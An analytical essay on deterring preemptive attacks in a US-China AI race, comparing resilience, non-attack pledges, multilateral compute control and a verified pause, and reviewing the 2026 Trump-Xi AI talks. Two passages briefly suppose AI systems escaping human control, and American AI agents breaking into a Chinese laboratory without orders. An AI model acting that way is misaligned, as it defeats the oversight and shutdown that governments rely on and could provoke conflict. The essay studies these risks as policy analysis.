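Governments can weaken the motives for an attack years before anyone plans one. How well a policy does this depends on whether it makes states less afraid of being overtaken, makes them less likely to misread a rival, and still works if one side cheats.

### Riding out an attack

In the 1950s a surprise attack could have destroyed many American bombers on the ground, which gave both superpowers a reason to strike first in a crisis. Submarines and buried missiles later weakened that incentive because they could survive a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller draw on this history in their AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they appeared, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster however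 AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open.

Under the test for attacking first, a state that was 80% sure its rival would dominate it had reason to attack if attacking would avert half of its loss, but not if it would avert only a fifth. Better protection for American data centres could lower China's estimate of how much of its loss an attack would avert from half to a fifth.

American countermeasures against Chinese weapons would reassure Americans but leave China as frightened as before. China would have to develop its own countermeasures to feel safer. Each side might also see the other's defences as preparation for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

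AGI Rideout does not depend on promises, so cheating cannot undermine it. Leaders would also lose less by waiting, which gives them time to check a doubtful report. But it does very little to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI. The race would continue, and if an AI escaped control, outsiders would find it harder to shut down a data centre built to survive sabotage.

### Promising not to attack

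Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would make this commitment official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two governments could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

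He does not expect these promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI projects, and keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, protect power grids and other essential services, and prepare to keep functioning during a disaster. It would keep several means of retaliation, so that no one could expect to attack it without being punished.

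A promise not to attack rival AGI projects would have a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, and the agreement has survived several rounds of fighting. But no listed site has produced something that could make the other country's nuclear weapons useless, as an AGI project might. A government could easily keep its promise while a rival's project seemed tolerable, but it would be most tempted to break it when the project seemed threatening, which is when the promise would be needed.

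Mazarr thinks a sudden lead is unlikely because he expects gradual progress, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and a usable advantage. That would give a state that falls behind time to catch up. If he is wrong and AI begins to improve itself within months, this approach to reducing the pressure to attack would be much weaker, because neither a promise nor steady investment would reassure the country in second place.

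Two parts of his plan also conflict. Washington would try to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing some of its own infrastructure. If Beijing did the same, each might know less about the other than it does today. Hidden sites also tend to make analysts assume the worst. Protecting sites without hiding them would avoid this problem.

### Sharing the threat among several states

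The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy keeps MAIM's threat of force but adds an international institution and gives more countries a share in enforcement. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put two industries essential to war under a common authority in the early 1950s. The AI institution would bring most of the world's frontier computing capacity into a few closely monitored sites. AI research above a set amount of compute could take place only at these sites, and members would share the resulting technology. A large enough minority of members could impose a pause even if the institution objected.

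If a member broke the rules, the institution would first restrict its access to the best models and finally its access to computing power. Member states could also act without the institution. A set share of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off chips remotely, and as a last resort a single state could bomb a site. The sites would be in remote places, as under MAIM.

A country that can use the same AI as its rivals has less reason to fear being overtaken. Whether the strategy reduces mistakes depends on how many states must agree before anyone acts. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 10% chance of wrongly judging a given innocent project dangerous and a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous one. The table assumes that they judge independently.

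| States that must agree | Chance of stopping an innocent project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | More than 99% |
| Three | 7% | 99% |
| Six | Less than 0.1% | 63% |

With these numbers, requiring three states to agree prevents most false alarms and still catches almost every dangerous project. The benefit shrinks if all ten rely on the same mistaken intelligence. A switch also makes mistakes easier to reverse, because members can turn the chips back on. Allowing a single state to bomb gives up both advantages. A government would be far slower to use missiles than a switch, but the more governments claim the right to bomb, the more likely one of them will act on a mistake.

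The switch might not stop a country determined to cheat. Every site needs a host country, which could seize the chips and try to disable the controls. Other members could then bomb the site, but if the host were the United States or China, they would face the same risk of nuclear war as any other attacker.

The worst problem is persuading Washington and Beijing to put most of their frontier computing capacity under international control. To do this, countries such as France and Britain would declare in advance that dangerous AI development outside a cooperative framework could lead them to escalate, eventually to missile strikes. They would deliberately leave the thresholds vague. The threats would therefore begin before there were shared sites, inspectors or switches to make them safer.

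### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far made much smaller commitments. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and described their aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the official accounts and found that the two sides meant different things by this phrase. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine.

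In September, AI came up in trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments then published separate statements announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

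A hotline for reporting incidents could prevent some misunderstandings. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were only going to help the ship. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders, Washington could warn Beijing in the same way. A warning before the Chinese found the intrusion would be much more believable than an explanation afterwards.

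Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

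Who staffs the talks matters because an AI incident could look like a military attack. According to a Fudan University analysis of the renewed talks, which cites Reuters, trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues. It helps that they meet often, but they do not command the forces that might respond. Officials also have to be willing to talk in a crisis, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

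Military contacts between the United States and China have also grown. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

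Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

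Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. A single approval might leave an AI to choose thousands of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Biden had already reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

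Human involvement could prevent an automated system from starting a war over a false signal. It would do much less to prevent a deliberate attack on a rival's AI project, because people would make that decision anyway. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working through such scenarios together in the dialogue would be useful, because each side would learn what the other might mistake for an attack.

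None of this has made either country less afraid of losing the AI race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing called the limits on renting "economic coercion" (WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

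On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its government. Mazarr wants this sort of assurance, though Colby also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of the AI dialogue's November session. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

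### A pause that both sides can check

A verified mutual pause would deal directly with the fear of being overtaken, because neither country would be advancing. It would also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, which resilience and talks do not. Neither government has offered one. In September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). But he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, which suggests he did not mean a pause.

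| Policy | Less fear of being overtaken? | Less misreading? | Does it survive cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Somewhat, for the country that prepares | Leaders have more time to check | Yes, because it needs no promises |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Yes, if AI advances gradually | Better intelligence helps, concealment hurts | The defences do, the promises do not |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Yes, once members share the technology | Yes, if several states must agree to act | Only if the host cannot disable the switches |
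| US-China agreements so far | No | A little, if the channel works | A false message could mislead the other side |
| Verified mutual pause | Yes, if both trust the checks | Yes, at sites open to inspectors | Only if inspectors catch the cheat early |

A pause removes the reason to attack only while each side believes the other has stopped. Suppose American intelligence reports a hidden Chinese training site, and such a report is eight times as likely if China is cheating as if it is not. If Washington put the chance of cheating at 5% before the report, it should raise its estimate to about 30%. An initial estimate of 15% should rise to about 59%.

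If successful cheating would lead to domination, counted as a loss of 100, an attack that averted half of that loss would have an expected gain of about 15 in the first case and 29 in the second. If the attack itself caused a loss of 21, only the more suspicious government would attack. The report is the same in both cases, so years of uneventful inspections could determine whether it leads to war.

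Restarting its own project is also a better option for the honest side than bombing. If it caught the cheat after two months, it would be about two months behind. The threat to restart might also discourage cheating. Jonathan Schell proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984), where countries would disarm but keep the ability to rebuild.

In a 2009 essay on a world without nuclear weapons, Thomas Schelling imagined a dozen countries with plans to rebuild them at short notice, each afraid that another would finish first. An AI pause that left large numbers of chips idle but ready to run could make countries just as nervous. If they dismantled the chips or put them under joint control, a country that cheated would need longer to get ahead and inspectors would have more time to notice, but a country that complied would also need longer to restart.

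Governments could begin with resilience and incident reporting, which need much less trust than a pause. But if they protected their AI projects from attack by scattering chips among secret sites, a later pause would be harder to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem with their missiles by putting them in hardened silos that satellites could still count. In 1972 they also agreed not to obstruct that counting by deliberate concealment.
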